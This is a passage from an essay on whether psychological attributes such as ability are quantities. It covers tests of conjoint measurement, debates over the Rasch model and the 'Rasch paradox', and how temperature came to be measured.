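Real rankings contain errors, because researchers usually estimate each cell from a sample of answers. Suppose ability and motivation combine additively, and the true rates of solving a problem are 52% for able people with low motivation and 48% for less able people with high motivation. Suppose also that the other two comparisons clearly favour ability. With 50 people in each group, the observed rates will be in the wrong order about 31% of the time, which looks like a violation of double cancellation. With 1,000 in each group, this will happen about 3.5% of the time. At that rate, a table with 100 tests would still produce three or four false violations on average.

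Noise can hide real violations just as easily. If the true rates were reversed, the table would still appear to pass about 31% of the time with samples of 50.

Ordinary significance tests don't suit this problem, because the hypothesis is a set of orderings that must all hold together. Wim van der Linden criticized Michell's tests of Thurstone's theory on this ground in 1994. George Karabatsos introduced a better method in 2001. It estimates the chance of success in every cell, assuming the required orderings hold, and calculates how far sampling error could plausibly move each observed rate. Rates outside that range count as violations. In 2009, Clintin Davis-Stober published a method that serves the same purpose within conventional statistics.

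In 2014 Benjamin Domingue improved Karabatsos's method and tested it on simulated answers and on a reading assessment designed to support an equal-interval scale. His software, ConjointChecks, is free, so researchers no longer need to write their own programs to separate violations from noise. They still need large samples, and the 42 possible rankings of a small table still limit how much they can learn from it.

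### Experiments on abilities and attitudes

In 1993, Lazar Stankov and Allison Cregan published the experiment closest to Michell's illustration. They asked people to complete series of letters, for example by working out what comes next in a repeating pattern. They varied how many items a person had to hold in working memory and used different time limits to vary motivation, with three levels of each factor. They recorded how long people took and how many series they got right on average. Both outcomes supported the cancellation conditions.

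The experimenters set the memory load themselves instead of inferring it from the answers, which is a great advantage over most test data. But a three-by-three table could easily have passed the test even if the factors were merely ordered, and the statistics ignored the order constraints. It is also unclear whether a shorter time limit changes only motivation. It might make people guess or skip the steps that use working memory, in which case the two factors would not be separate.

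In 1979, Roger Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer tested the conditions of conjoint measurement on existing answers to a questionnaire about the parole of convicts and an intelligence test taken by Danish troops. They found considerable violations in the parole data but not in the intelligence data. They recorded many cases as "no test", which count as passes on Michell's later analysis, so their results favoured the conditions more than they thought. The contrast between the two data sets at least shows that the conditions can fail in practice.

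The result for reading ability was less favourable. Andrew Kyngdon (2011) tabulated success rates with readers grouped by total score and questions ordered by their difficulty on the Lexile scale, a commercial scale that assigns numbers to both readers and texts. Using Karabatsos's method, he found that the rates satisfied the cancellation conditions only if he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the Lexile difficulties. The rearranged table is poor evidence that reading ability is a quantity, because rearranging a table until it passes is much the same as dropping test questions that fit badly. Reading ability could still be a quantity if the Lexile scale has the difficulties wrong.

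Grouping readers by total score also weakens the independence check. Readers with higher totals must, on average, have higher success rates on the questions that make up the total, so the grouping itself creates some of the order in the table. Sorting readers by their scores on a separate test would avoid this.

Attitude researchers apply the conditions differently. Suppose statements A, B, C and D run in order from most hostile to most favourable. If people choose the statement closest to their own position, as Coombs's unfolding theory holds, preference switches from A to D at the midpoint between A and D, and from B to C at the midpoint between B and C. If the midpoint between A and D comes first, the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. The order of the midpoints therefore contains information about distances, and additive structure restricts which orders are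 possible.

Michell and two later studies each used six attitude statements, which have 15 midpoints, and obtained nearly perfect fits. Michell calculated that a random order of these midpoints has a 0.59 probability of satisfying double cancellation. If a quantitative attribute always satisfies it, each study multiplies the odds that the attribute is quantitative by only about 1.7, and three independent studies multiply them by about five.

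Kyngdon and Richards made the test harder in 2007 by using eight statements, which have 28 midpoints. This time the order of the midpoints violated double cancellation. The violation does not prove that attitudes are merely ordered, since people may not choose the closest statement, or may not agree about what a statement means. But the favourable results came from less demanding tests, which a random order would often pass.

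### Experiments on loudness

Loudness is easier to test because an experimenter can set the sound pressure in each ear precisely and ask the same listener for hundreds of judgments. The two factors are the sound levels in the left and right ears, and the outcome is how loud the combined sound seems. If each ear contributes its own amount of loudness and the amounts add, the listener's ranking of the combinations should satisfy the cancellation conditions.

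Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt (1972), in *Binaural Additivity of Loudness*, concluded that loudness adds across the ears, provided both ears receive some sound. They also derived loudness scales from the experiment, and these agreed well with the usual scales, which come from asking people to assign numbers to sounds. This agreement gives the derived scales some support because the two methods use quite different judgments, although Birnbaum's results raise doubts about what people are doing when they assign numbers.

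In 1983 Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard Strube tested loudness across the ears again, and this time double cancellation failed. They pointed out that much of the evidence on earlier scales could not have settled whether loudnesses add, because whether they appear to add depends on the spacing of the scale, and nobody could test whether the spacing of people's numerical judgments was right. They also noted that tests of double cancellation are highly redundant, which makes the results hard to interpret.

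In 2005, Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce addressed the redundancy problem by testing the Thomsen condition, which replaces the inequalities in double cancellation with exact matches. A listener adjusts one sound until it is as loud as another, then does the same for a second pair. If the condition holds, these two matches imply a third. It held for loudness across the ears. In 2011, Luce and Steingrimsson reported that an equivalent condition, which avoids a practical difficulty with the Thomsen condition, held for both loudness and brightness.

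Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) point out that testing conditions like these directly avoids having to estimate the curve that relates sound pressure to loudness, which may differ a good deal between listeners. If the theory is right, each listener should satisfy the same conditions even if their curves differ. In a typical ability test, by contrast, each cell averages over different people, and the average may follow a rule that fits none of them.

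Loudness does not always add. In *Additivity of loudness across critical bands*, Hubner and Ellermeier (1993) tested whether it adds across critical bands, the frequency ranges that the ear processes more or less separately. Earlier work suggested that it does. They paired a 2 kHz tone with one at 5 kHz or 3 kHz and used a more sensitive procedure, which allows for variation in a listener's judgments. They found systematic deviations from additivity and attribute them to masking, in which one tone makes another harder to hear, with the lower tone having the stronger effect. If they are right, the tones interfered with each other before their loudnesses could add, so the failure of additivity gives little reason to deny that loudness is a quantity.

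A pass can also be interpreted in more than one way. A listener whose judgments followed the total sound power reaching both ears would satisfy every cancellation condition, because power is a physical quantity. The experiments are good evidence that something between the ears and the judgment combines additively, but establishing whether it is the sensation of loudness requires a theory of hearing as well as the experimental data.

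### Factors that do not add

Two quantities can also violate the conditions because they combine by a rule other than addition. For example, the distance between a car and a petrol station on a straight road depends on the positions of both. If there are several stations, moving the car east can bring it closer to some and take it further from others, so even independence fails. Yet positions along a road differ by lengths, which are the standard example of a quantity. A psychologist who found this pattern should consider whether the outcome depends on how close the values of the two attributes are, as in unfolding theory, before concluding that one of the attributes is not a quantity.

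David Krantz and Amos Tversky extended conjoint measurement to other rules in the late 1960s. With three factors, such as ability, practice and motivation, the simplest rules fall into four classes:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Additive | ability + practice + motivation |
| Distributive | (ability + practice) × motivation |
| Dual distributive | ability × practice + motivation |
| Multiplicative | ability × practice × motivation |

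These rules impose different cancellation conditions, so a ranking can count against some of them and support others. Under the distributive rule, practice makes little difference to someone with almost no motivation, whereas under the dual distributive rule it matters just as much at any level of motivation. In his 2011 paper, Kyngdon simulated test answers from a model with a distributive structure and found that they satisfied the distributive conditions.

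By 1986 the theory had been extended to factors that do not combine additively at all. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, reviewed these generalisations, with examples such as the loudness of a sound that varies in intensity and frequency. But someone who tries one rule for combining the factors after another until the data fit has given the quantity hypothesis many chances to succeed. A test is more convincing if a theory of the task specifies the rule in advance, for the same reasons that it should specify the questions.

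### Why so few psychologists used it

Conjoint measurement has had some success in the study of decisions. Krantz used it to write the formal proof behind prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1979. Marketing researchers use a related technique, conjoint analysis, to estimate how much buyers value each feature of a product, though they usually assume that the values add without testing this. Researchers who study abilities and personality still rarely use conjoint measurement.

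In 1992, Cliff explained why the revolution that the theory might have started had not happened. Michell (2009) uses his remark that it "has not yet occurred" as an epigraph in *Quantitative psychology and the revolution in measurement theory*. Karabatsos and his successors have since greatly reduced one of the obstacles Cliff identified, the theory's trouble with error. The shortage of striking results remains, at least for abilities.

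Krantz and Thomas Wallsten shared the disappointment, but wrote in 2019 that they should never have expected so much. People measured lengths and weights successfully for centuries before anyone wrote down axioms for them. They think axioms are mainly useful for exposing the assumptions behind a procedure, and that a failed axiom can show what has gone wrong. For instance, velocities don't add in the ordinary way when one of the objects is a beam of light. They also say psychology already has many interval and ratio scales, some from conjoint measurement and others from statistical models of people's choices.

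This reply works better for perception and decision-making, the source of most of their examples, than for abilities. The history of length does not help much either, because people could see that the lengths of rods add when laid end to end long before they had axioms. Since nobody has seen abilities add, axioms for abilities have to do more than formalize an established practice.

### Trendler's objection

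Günter Trendler argued in 2009 that the revolution cannot happen. In his view, physicists learned to measure by building apparatus that isolated a few factors, held everything else constant and reliably produced the same effect. He thought psychologists cannot manipulate or control mental attributes well enough to establish the regular relations on which measurement depends. They cannot, for example, set a person's motivation to a chosen level without affecting ability, then return it to exactly the same level the next day.

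One reply is that Trendler asks for more experimental control than physicists have. A reader commenting on Gelman's (2019) blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* wrote that Georg Ohm's needles never pointed in exactly the same direction when he was establishing his law of electrical resistance. If equal conditions had to produce identical readings, nobody could measure anything. The reader added that researchers have experimental and statistical methods for checking whether a manipulation affects only the intended factor.

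Markus and Borsboom (2012) raise a different objection in *The cat came back*, which is that Trendler seems to confuse what must be true for measurement to work with what researchers must know. A thermometer, for example, works only if its liquid expands regularly with temperature, but people used thermometers before they could show that it did. The distinction is sound, but it is of limited help to a psychologist trying to find out whether ability is a quantity, because her question is about what she can come to know. In a later rejoinder, Trendler concentrated on Kyngdon, who had gone further than the other critics by suggesting that psychology may already have achieved measurement.

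Trendler extended the argument in *Conjoint measurement undone* (2019), whose abstract Gelman reprints. Supporters of conjoint measurement say that a researcher only needs to order the outcomes. Trendler replies that a derived quantity, such as density, can be determined only through other quantities that indicate its level. A researcher who already has those quantities can measure in the traditional indirect way and doesn't need conjoint measurement. Trendler had made a shorter version of this case in a 2011 online exchange, *Farewell to Conjoint Measurement*, where he argued that data can satisfy the axioms without providing a measurement if there is no standard sequence. Another participant agreed that derived measurement is useless for abilities, attitudes and personality traits unless someone finds basic psychological quantities to derive them from, but disputed that this makes conjoint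 measurement superfluous.

Trendler overlooks how much people can learn from order without numbers. Oil floats on water, for example, so people can rank some liquids by density without measuring mass or volume, and listeners can say which of two sounds is louder. Michell (2019), in *Conjoint measurement underdone*, also objects that Trendler confuses standard sequences, which people construct, with series of equal magnitudes, which exist in any quantity whether or not anyone constructs a sequence. The theory of conjoint measurement presupposes only the series of equal magnitudes. A researcher can therefore test the cancellation conditions without being able to mark off equal steps, just as someone could discover that lengths add without using a ruler.

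Trendler's argument about control is stronger. Double cancellation compares the effects of the same step in ability at different levels of motivation, so the step has to stay the same. If people in the "high ability, low motivation" group are also more tired or anxious than the other high-ability people, the table may fail even if ability is a quantity, or pass even if it is not. In the loudness experiments, the researcher can turn a dial back to the same setting. In the letter-series experiment, Stankov and Cregan could reset the memory load and the time limit in this way, but not motivation. A stronger test of ability would use factors that the researcher can reset, such as memory load and the number of rules in a problem, with at least four levels of each and enough trials per person to check each person's table separately.

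## Whether a well-fitting item response model is enough

Few psychologists run experiments like these on abilities. Those who want more than a total score from a test usually fit an item response model to the answers, and many treat a good fit as enough to claim that they have measured the ability. This claim is strongest for Rasch's model, because it combines ability and difficulty by subtraction, the kind of structure that conjoint measurement tests for.

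### Rasch's formula

The model gives the probability P that a particular person answers a particular question correctly:

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, δ (delta) is the question's difficulty, and e is the constant approximately equal to 2.718. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 88% by two units, and 95% by three.

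Michell shows that the ratio version used earlier is the same model on another scale. If we write A for e^θ and D for e^δ, the formula becomes:

P = (A/D) / (1 + A/D)

The odds of a correct answer are then A/D. Both versions give the same probabilities, but they space abilities differently. Three people with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 in the first version have abilities of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 in the second, so the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one. Even someone who knew that the model was exactly true would therefore have to choose which gaps to call equal.

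The model makes predictions that can fail. If two questions differ in difficulty by one unit, then among people who get exactly one of them right, the odds that it was the easier one are A/D for the easier question divided by A/D for the harder one. The person's ability cancels out, leaving odds of 2.72 to 1, so 73% of these people should have got the easier question right, whatever their ability. Rasch called this property specific objectivity, because it lets us compare two questions regardless of who answered them. The same mathematics lets us compare two people regardless of which questions they answered.

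### A probabilistic version of conjoint measurement

In Rasch's model, the logarithm of the odds of success is θ − δ. Suppose we knew every person's true chance of success on every question and put the log odds in a table. Under the model, each entry would be a row value minus a column value, so the order of the entries would meet every cancellation condition. Conjoint measurement allows any rescaling that preserves order, whereas Rasch's model specifies one. Rasch's model also allows for chance in people's answers, which conjoint measurement in its original form does not.

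Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), tested this connection on the parole and army data mentioned earlier. They grouped people by total score and calculated the share of each group that succeeded on each item. They then used a computer program to search for the rescaling that brought these shares closest to being additive, without assuming Rasch's formula. They compared the resulting values with Rasch estimates and counted violations of double cancellation, using the stricter of two versions of the test.

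| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 490 | 1,094 |
| Correlation between the two sets of ability values | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Correlation between the two sets of item values | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Departure from additivity after the best rescaling ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Violations, as a share of testable cases | 24% | 11% |

The correlations are nearly as high for the parole records, where the conditions often fail, so agreement between two ways of producing a scale is little evidence that the scale measures a quantity. The overall fit figure for the parole records was also a poor guide. It was 0.91, where 1 is expected and higher figures mean worse fit. Perline and colleagues thought this fit was too good, yet the difficulty of six of the nine items changed from one score group to another.

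Among released convicts with four favourable answers out of nine, 24% had finished high school or an equivalent, and 12% had at most two prior convictions. Among those with seven, the figures were 47% and 85%. Schooling was the "easier" of these two items in the first group and the harder in the second, a reversal that no choice of Rasch abilities and difficulties can produce.

The recruits' answers fit much better, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Perline and colleagues cite violation rates of 0.2% to 2.6% from the 1972 loudness experiment as a baseline for the parole records. They don't apply it to the recruits, whose violation rate is more than four times the top of that range. Some of the recruits' violations are probably sampling error, since the smallest score group had only ten people. But Rasch had pooled the 16 questions into seven sets, which may have averaged out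 some real violations. Perline and colleagues also acknowledge that grouping people by total score is justified only if Rasch's model holds, so this check relies on the model.

Andrew Kyngdon objected in 2008 to the claim that Rasch's model is a form of conjoint measurement. Measurement theorists start from an empirical relational system, which is a set of objects with relations that people can establish by observation, such as rods they can compare and lay end to end. Kyngdon argued that Rasch's model does not start from such a system, because its additive relations hold between probabilities, and nobody can observe a person's probability of answering a question. Borsboom and Mellenbergh had granted in 2004 that these probabilities cannot be observed.

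Borsboom and Zand Scholten replied to Kyngdon in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008). They agree that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically achieve conjoint measurement, but they think it could in principle. That depends on what we accept as an empirical relational system, which they regard as an unsettled philosophical question. Kyngdon's standard seems too strict, since scientists estimate many probabilities that they cannot observe. But Borsboom and Zand Scholten's concession matters more to a test developer, because it means that a good fit alone is not enough.

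### What a good fit tests

Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that a good fit tests the quantity hypothesis jointly with the model's other assumptions, but their defence covers only item response models. In classical test theory, the older approach, a person's "true score" is the average score they would get if they could take the same test endlessly under the same conditions. Such an average can be defined for any test, so no data can contradict the theory, and they accept that Michell's charge applies to it. Item response models can fail to fit the data, as Rasch's did with the parole records.

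This gives a good fit some value, but not much if the model would easily fit an attribute that isn't a quantity. Michell argues that it would, and not only because developers discard questions that fit badly. He cites his own attitude statements and examples from a textbook by Trevor Bond and Christine Fox, in which tasks based on Piaget's purely ordinal theory fit Rasch's model.

A model can even fit perfectly when the attribute has only two levels. Suppose, as in the earlier example about Spearman, that the only relevant difference among pupils is whether they have had lessons in a subject. Their success rates on three questions are:

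| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Lessons | 50% | 67% | 80% |

Lessons multiply the odds of success by four on every question. The ratio form of Rasch's model reproduces the table exactly, with abilities of 1 and 4 and difficulties of 4, 2 and 1. But whether someone has had lessons is not a quantity. If the test had ten questions like these, standard software would still give a different ability estimate for each total from 1 to 9.

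Lessons would rarely help equally on every question in a real test. But a developer could start with fifty questions and drop those on which lessons helped unusually much or little, and the rest would fit the model better. An analyst might notice the two groups if the model also assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, but Rasch's formula does not require that assumption.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that anyone who believes an ability is real and quantitative should not expect Rasch's model to fit. The model requires success to rise equally steeply with ability on every question, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if real questions did this exactly. This is a good reason not to treat misfit as proof that an ability isn't a quantity, but the argument doesn't make a good fit stronger evidence that it is one. Psychometricians often let the steepness vary between questions,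 and a model with more adjustable values can fit more kinds of data.

### Distances that come from error

Michell's most important argument is that the distances in an item response model depend on an assumption about error. In a description he borrows from the psychologist J. P. Sutcliffe, chance raises or lowers a person's ability each time they attempt a question, and they succeed if the total is at least as high as the question's difficulty. Without chance, we could learn from a correct answer only that the person's ability is at least equal to the difficulty. So any information about distance must come from how often chance changes the outcome, and to convert that frequency into a distance we have to assume how the errors are distributed.

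Suppose Dan succeeds on 73% of questions of a certain difficulty, and Eve on 88%. Both have more ability than the questions require, but the size of Eve's advantage compared with Dan's depends on the assumed errors:

| Assumed distribution of errors | Eve's advantage divided by Dan's |
|---|---|
| Uniform: all errors within a fixed range are equally likely | 1.6 |
| Normal: the usual bell curve | 1.9 |
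| Logistic: the distribution in Rasch's model | 2.0 |
| Cauchy: very large errors are fairly common | 2.9 |

Eve ranks above Dan in every row, so the choice changes the distances but not the order. Michell says that the distances are what psychometricians want most, and that they get them from what they know least about, which here is the choice.

Data from many questions can narrow the choice of error distribution. If the errors have the same distribution on every question, a table of success rates that is additive under one distribution will generally not be additive under another. Michell allows for this when he says that, if the distribution is unknown, only order follows from the answers unless the cancellation conditions hold. But the normal and logistic curves are so similar that it would take a very large sample to tell them apart, and developers usually choose the distribution before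 they see any answers.

### The Rasch paradox

If the distances come from error, they should disappear when the error does. Suppose testers remove almost everything that makes people's answers vary, such as noise, fatigue and lucky guesses, so that success rises ten times as steeply with ability. Someone whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty used to fail 27% of the time and now fails about 45 times in a million. Someone two units above used to fail 12% of the time and now fails about twice in a billion. No real test could tell these two people apart. With no error at all, everyone would pass every question up to their own level and fail every question above it. The answers would then fit Guttman's model, which gives only an order.

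The Rasch paradox is that better control of error, which leads to better measurement in most sciences, removes the distances altogether in the Rasch model. Michell compares this to astronomers who think they can see planets around a star through a haze. If the haze cleared and the planets vanished, the astronomers would conclude that the haze had created them.

Software that fits Rasch's model normally fixes the steepness of the response curves, so it in effect expresses ability in units of error. If error fell by half, all the estimated distances between people would double. Pupils who moved from a noisy hall to a quiet room could seem to differ much more in ability, even though none of them had changed.

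However, the paradox doesn't show that ability is not a quantity. Imagine a balance in a gusty wind that shows only which pan is heavier. One parcel outweighs a standard weight in 73% of weighings and another in 88%. Someone who knew how the gusts were distributed could work out how much heavier the second parcel was. In still air, both parcels would outweigh the standard every time, so the results wouldn't show how much heavier the second was, but weight would still be a quantity. With weight, though, we can study the gusts using objects of known weight, and check the answer by putting two weights in one pan. Nobody has checked the errors in test answers in either way.

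Psychometricians disagree about whether the paradox exists. Klaas Sijtsma denied it in 2012. Stephen Humphry replied in 2013 that it can occur if the measurement procedure is precise enough. *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox* (Sijtsma and Emons, 2013) replies that the debate mixes up the formal model, ideas about what people do when they answer questions, and the data. It argues that there is no paradox once these are kept apart.

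Keeping them apart removes any contradiction, because a model that includes error implies nothing about what would happen without error. But it makes it harder to infer from a good fit that the ability is a quantity. If the equal intervals belong to the formal model, psychologists need separate evidence that the ability has them too.

Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintained that the paradox is genuine. He also clarified that he sees a significant role for conjoint measurement alongside item response models and does not want it to replace them. A researcher could, for instance, use a model to estimate the success rates and then test whether their order meets the cancellation conditions. Michell also sketched an argument that test questions reveal a feature of abilities that is logically incompatible with quantity. If that argument succeeds,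 abilities are not quantities, and improving the models will not change that.

According to *Measurement Theory*, Sijtsma also objected on practical grounds that a serious switch to conjoint measurement would bring psychological research to a halt. The chapter questions what would be wrong with a pause if it improved the research. In any case, the disruption a test would cause has no bearing on whether ability is a quantity.

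### The same answers on a different scale

*The emperor's new measurement model* (2011) describes Humphry's measurement model as theoretically interesting but impossible to test because it is not identified, which means that different values for its unknowns lead to the same predictions. Rasch's model avoids this only because Rasch fixed the shape of its curves. If the curves can change along with the scale, many different spacings of ability fit any set of answers equally well.

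For example, we can replace every ability with its cube:

| | Fay | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on Rasch's scale | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability on the cubed scale | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Success on a question of difficulty 0 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Success on a question of difficulty 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |

On the cubed scale, we find someone's chance of success by taking the cube root of their ability before applying Rasch's formula. Every probability and measure of fit stays the same, but Hana is seven times as far above Gus as Gus is above Fay, whereas the two gaps are equal on Rasch's scale. Any other rescaling that preserves order also leaves the probabilities and fit unchanged, as long as we undo it inside the formula.

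Rasch's scale is special because the curves for all the questions have the same shape on it and differ only in position, whereas on the cubed scale their shapes differ. A defender of the model can fairly point out that physicists choose scales in a similar way. They could cube every length, but then the number for two rods laid end to end would no longer be the sum of the numbers for the separate rods. Nobody concludes from the possibility of cubing lengths that length is merely ordered.

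The comparison with length shows that rescaling does not refute the quantity hypothesis. A good fit is evidence that some scale gives all the curves the same shape. Order alone doesn't guarantee that such a scale exists, and for the parole items none could. But the existence of such a scale is a fact about the success rates, which depend on error as well as ability. The example of the lessons shows that the rates can have this structure when the attribute does not. With rods, by contrast, the numbers represent a relation between the lengths themselves.

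### Equal intervals in log-odds

Susan Embretson wrote that attributes of this kind have no natural metric, but she still defends item response models. She argues that when answers fit Rasch's model, equal differences in ability between people correspond to equal differences in the log-odds of solving a question. This is correct, because if the model fits, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72 for every person on every question.

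A well-fitting item response model is useful even if nobody knows whether ability is a quantity. For example, a school could use one to report that a course had doubled pupils' odds of success on every question, for weak and strong pupils alike, and teachers would understand the claim.

But intervals in the ratio version of the model have a uniform meaning too. One more unit of A adds the same amount to the odds of success on a given question, wherever the person started. The two versions still differ on which gaps between people are equal, so a uniform meaning can't make one set of gaps the true one. Embretson's defence justifies log-odds as a convention for describing performance, but not the claim that the weak and strong pupils gained equal amounts of ability. Michell makes the general point that usefulness is never a sufficient reason to accept an empirical claim as true.

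### Quantity by definition

Some advocates of Rasch's model claim much more for it. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* calls the model the necessary and sufficient means of turning ordinal counts into linear measures. In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, Linacre and Fisher defend it against criticism from Goldstein, a statistician. Linacre argues that Rasch measures have the practical status of physical measures because the model's values can be shown to be additive. But the values add because the formula subtracts one from another, and they would also add for the pupils with and without lessons.

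Bond (2003), in *Validity and assessment*, more carefully treats the model as a set of rigorous prescriptions for what scientific measurement in the social sciences would be like if anyone achieved it. On this view, if the data don't fit the model, the test has fallen short of the standard. That is a sensible way to improve a test, but it means test developers are working towards the model as a standard rather than trying to refute it as a hypothesis.

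Graves (2003), in *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, takes Michell's argument more seriously than most supporters of the Rasch model do, but he thinks it proves too much, because it implies that nobody could ever show that a psychological attribute is measurable. No behaviour depends on exactly one trait, he reasons, so with enough data any psychological test would violate the cancellation conditions. He suggests two ways to avoid this conclusion.

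One of Graves's two proposals is to accept attributes that are close enough to being quantitative. He points out that Newton's mechanics also fails sufficiently precise tests, but engineers can build good bridges with it. This proposal is the better of the two and keeps the quantity hypothesis open to evidence. It could support a claim of approximate quantity if researchers set the tolerance in advance and showed that merely ordered attributes usually fall outside it. A tolerance based on overall fit would not work, because an additive formula can fit closely even when double cancellation fails.

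Graves's other proposal is to define an ideal attribute that is quantitative within the model, just as one might describe a vibrating piano string as a pure sine wave. The wave's frequency is a quantity even if the real string also vibrates in other ways. Researchers then ask only how much of people's behaviour the ideal attribute explains. Graves acknowledges that no data could show that this attribute is not quantitative. His proposal therefore justifies a useful model but does not answer Michell's question. For the string, physicists also have independent evidence that time and distance are quantities.

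The most promising reply from this group relies on a theory of what makes questions difficult. *Thurstone-type Thresholds*, a page on a website about Rasch's model, reports that an equation can predict difficulty so well that a computer program can write new questions to order and give each a difficulty value. The page also argues that the Rasch scale must have equal intervals, because otherwise a linear equation could not account for so much of the variation in difficulty.

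Predicting difficulty in this way meets Michell's demand that questions come from a theory, which a good fit alone does not. But a high percentage doesn't establish the conclusion about intervals. If five questions had true difficulties of 1 to 5 and a scale squared them, a linear equation based on the true values would still account for 96% of the variation in the squared values. A better test would be to fix the equation in advance, apply it to new questions, and see whether it predicts their difficulty more accurately on Rasch's scale than on other scales that keep the same order.

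## Building the case without a crucial test

Physicists accepted temperature as a quantity without running a decisive test of the kind Michell asks for. They built the case over more than two centuries, and much of the early evidence rested on assumptions nobody could check. Some philosophers and psychometricians think psychologists could build a case for mental attributes in the same way. In *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, Sherry (2011) argues that temperature is a better model for mental attributes than anything in measurement theory.

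### How temperature became more than an order

The first instruments were thermoscopes, which date from the late sixteenth century, according to the Whipple Museum's *Early Thermometers and Temperature Scales*. The liquid in a thermoscope moved as it warmed or cooled, so people could rank things by temperature but learn nothing more. Makers later marked degrees on the tubes, but Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standard. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, gave makers a shared standard, but two fixed points don't determine how the degrees between them should be spaced.

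The spacing depended on the liquid. The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a well-known history of the problem, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces these readings in degrees Celsius:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers rank the five temperatures in the same order. But the second and third steps are equal on the mercury thermometer and 21 and 31 degrees on the water thermometer. To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would need to know the true temperatures, which would require a thermometer they could already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Psychologists have the same problem when they want to know how test scores relate to ability.

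Mixing hot and cold substances provided evidence about more than the order of temperatures. Sherry credits the chemist Joseph Black, whose work around 1760 made it possible to tell a thermometer from a thermoscope. Black distinguished temperature from the amount of heat, and found that substances differ in how much heat they need to warm by one degree. Suppose a kilogram of oil at 50° and a kilogram of water at 20° settle at 30°. The oil cools by 20° while the water warms by 10°, so the oil needs half as much heat per degree as the water. We can then predict that two kilograms of oil at 80° and one of water at 20° will settle at 50°. If we squared all the readings, we would calculate from the first mixture that oil needs 31% as much heat as water, and from the second that it needs 27%, so no single figure would fit both.

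In 1772 Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions, calculating the temperature of each mixture, and checking which thermometer came closest. On his scale of 80 degrees, a mixture calculated to be at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid. But his evidence about the spacing of degrees depended on the assumption that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

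Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, tried to test thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C, even at 340°C. Only the air thermometers passed his test, but this did not prove that they were correct, as Granados Mateo (2026) also notes in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The air thermometers would have agreed just as well if Regnault had stretched all their scales in the same way.

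Even so, his figures contain more than an order. The pressure at 0°C was 763 millimetres of mercury in one air thermometer and 583 in the other, but in both it was about 2.22 times as high at 340°C. Density and temperature therefore seem to contribute separate factors to the pressure, the kind of structure conjoint measurement tests for. As with ability and motivation, this leaves a choice of scale, because equal steps in temperature could either add equal amounts to the pressure or multiply it by equal factors.

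William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that didn't depend on any physical thermometer (NYU notes). He based it on an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between. On his first scale, from 1848, a unit of heat does the same work for every degree it falls. On the scale he adopted in the 1850s, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Both scales put objects in the same order, but objects at 100, 200 and 400 degrees on the later scale are equally spaced on the earlier one.

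So even Thomson's engine did not show which steps were equal. Skow (2011) argues in *Does Temperature Have a Metric Structure?* that thermodynamics gave only weak reasons to think temperature was more than an order. In his view, the one strong reason came from statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. In a simple gas, temperature on Thomson's later scale is proportional to the average energy of that motion, and energy is a quantity.

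### Laws that link several quantities

The same temperature scale also appears in several exact laws. Suppose the pressure of a gas in a rigid container is a third higher in a hot bath than in a cool one. On Thomson's later scale, the two temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. An ideal engine running between the baths will convert a quarter of the heat it absorbs into work, and a black surface at the higher temperature will radiate about 3.2 times as much heat as one at the lower. Physicists can measure pressure, work and radiation separately, so each prediction could fail.

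If we square the two temperatures but keep the law for the engine, the predicted share of heat turned into work rises from 25% to 44%. A correlation between reading scores and exam marks is a much less demanding test, because it hardly changes if we stretch the reading scale.

Someone who thinks temperature is merely ordered could reply that we can rewrite every law to suit the squared temperatures, and that any two effects of one ordered state will be related somehow. Both points are true. But order alone gives no reason to expect simple laws with the same spacing to keep working for new gases, engines and surfaces. Success of this kind supports the quantity hypothesis under five conditions:

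- Researchers measure the other quantities without using the scale they are testing.
- They fix the spacing and the form of each law before they collect new results.
- The predictions are exact enough for other plausible spacings to fail.
- The same spacing works in several laws.
- Instruments that rely on different effects agree. In 1837 Claude Pouillet used an electrical thermometer, which he had checked against an air thermometer, to find the freezing point of mercury. The NYU notes give his result as −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree.

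### Could some attributes never be quantities?

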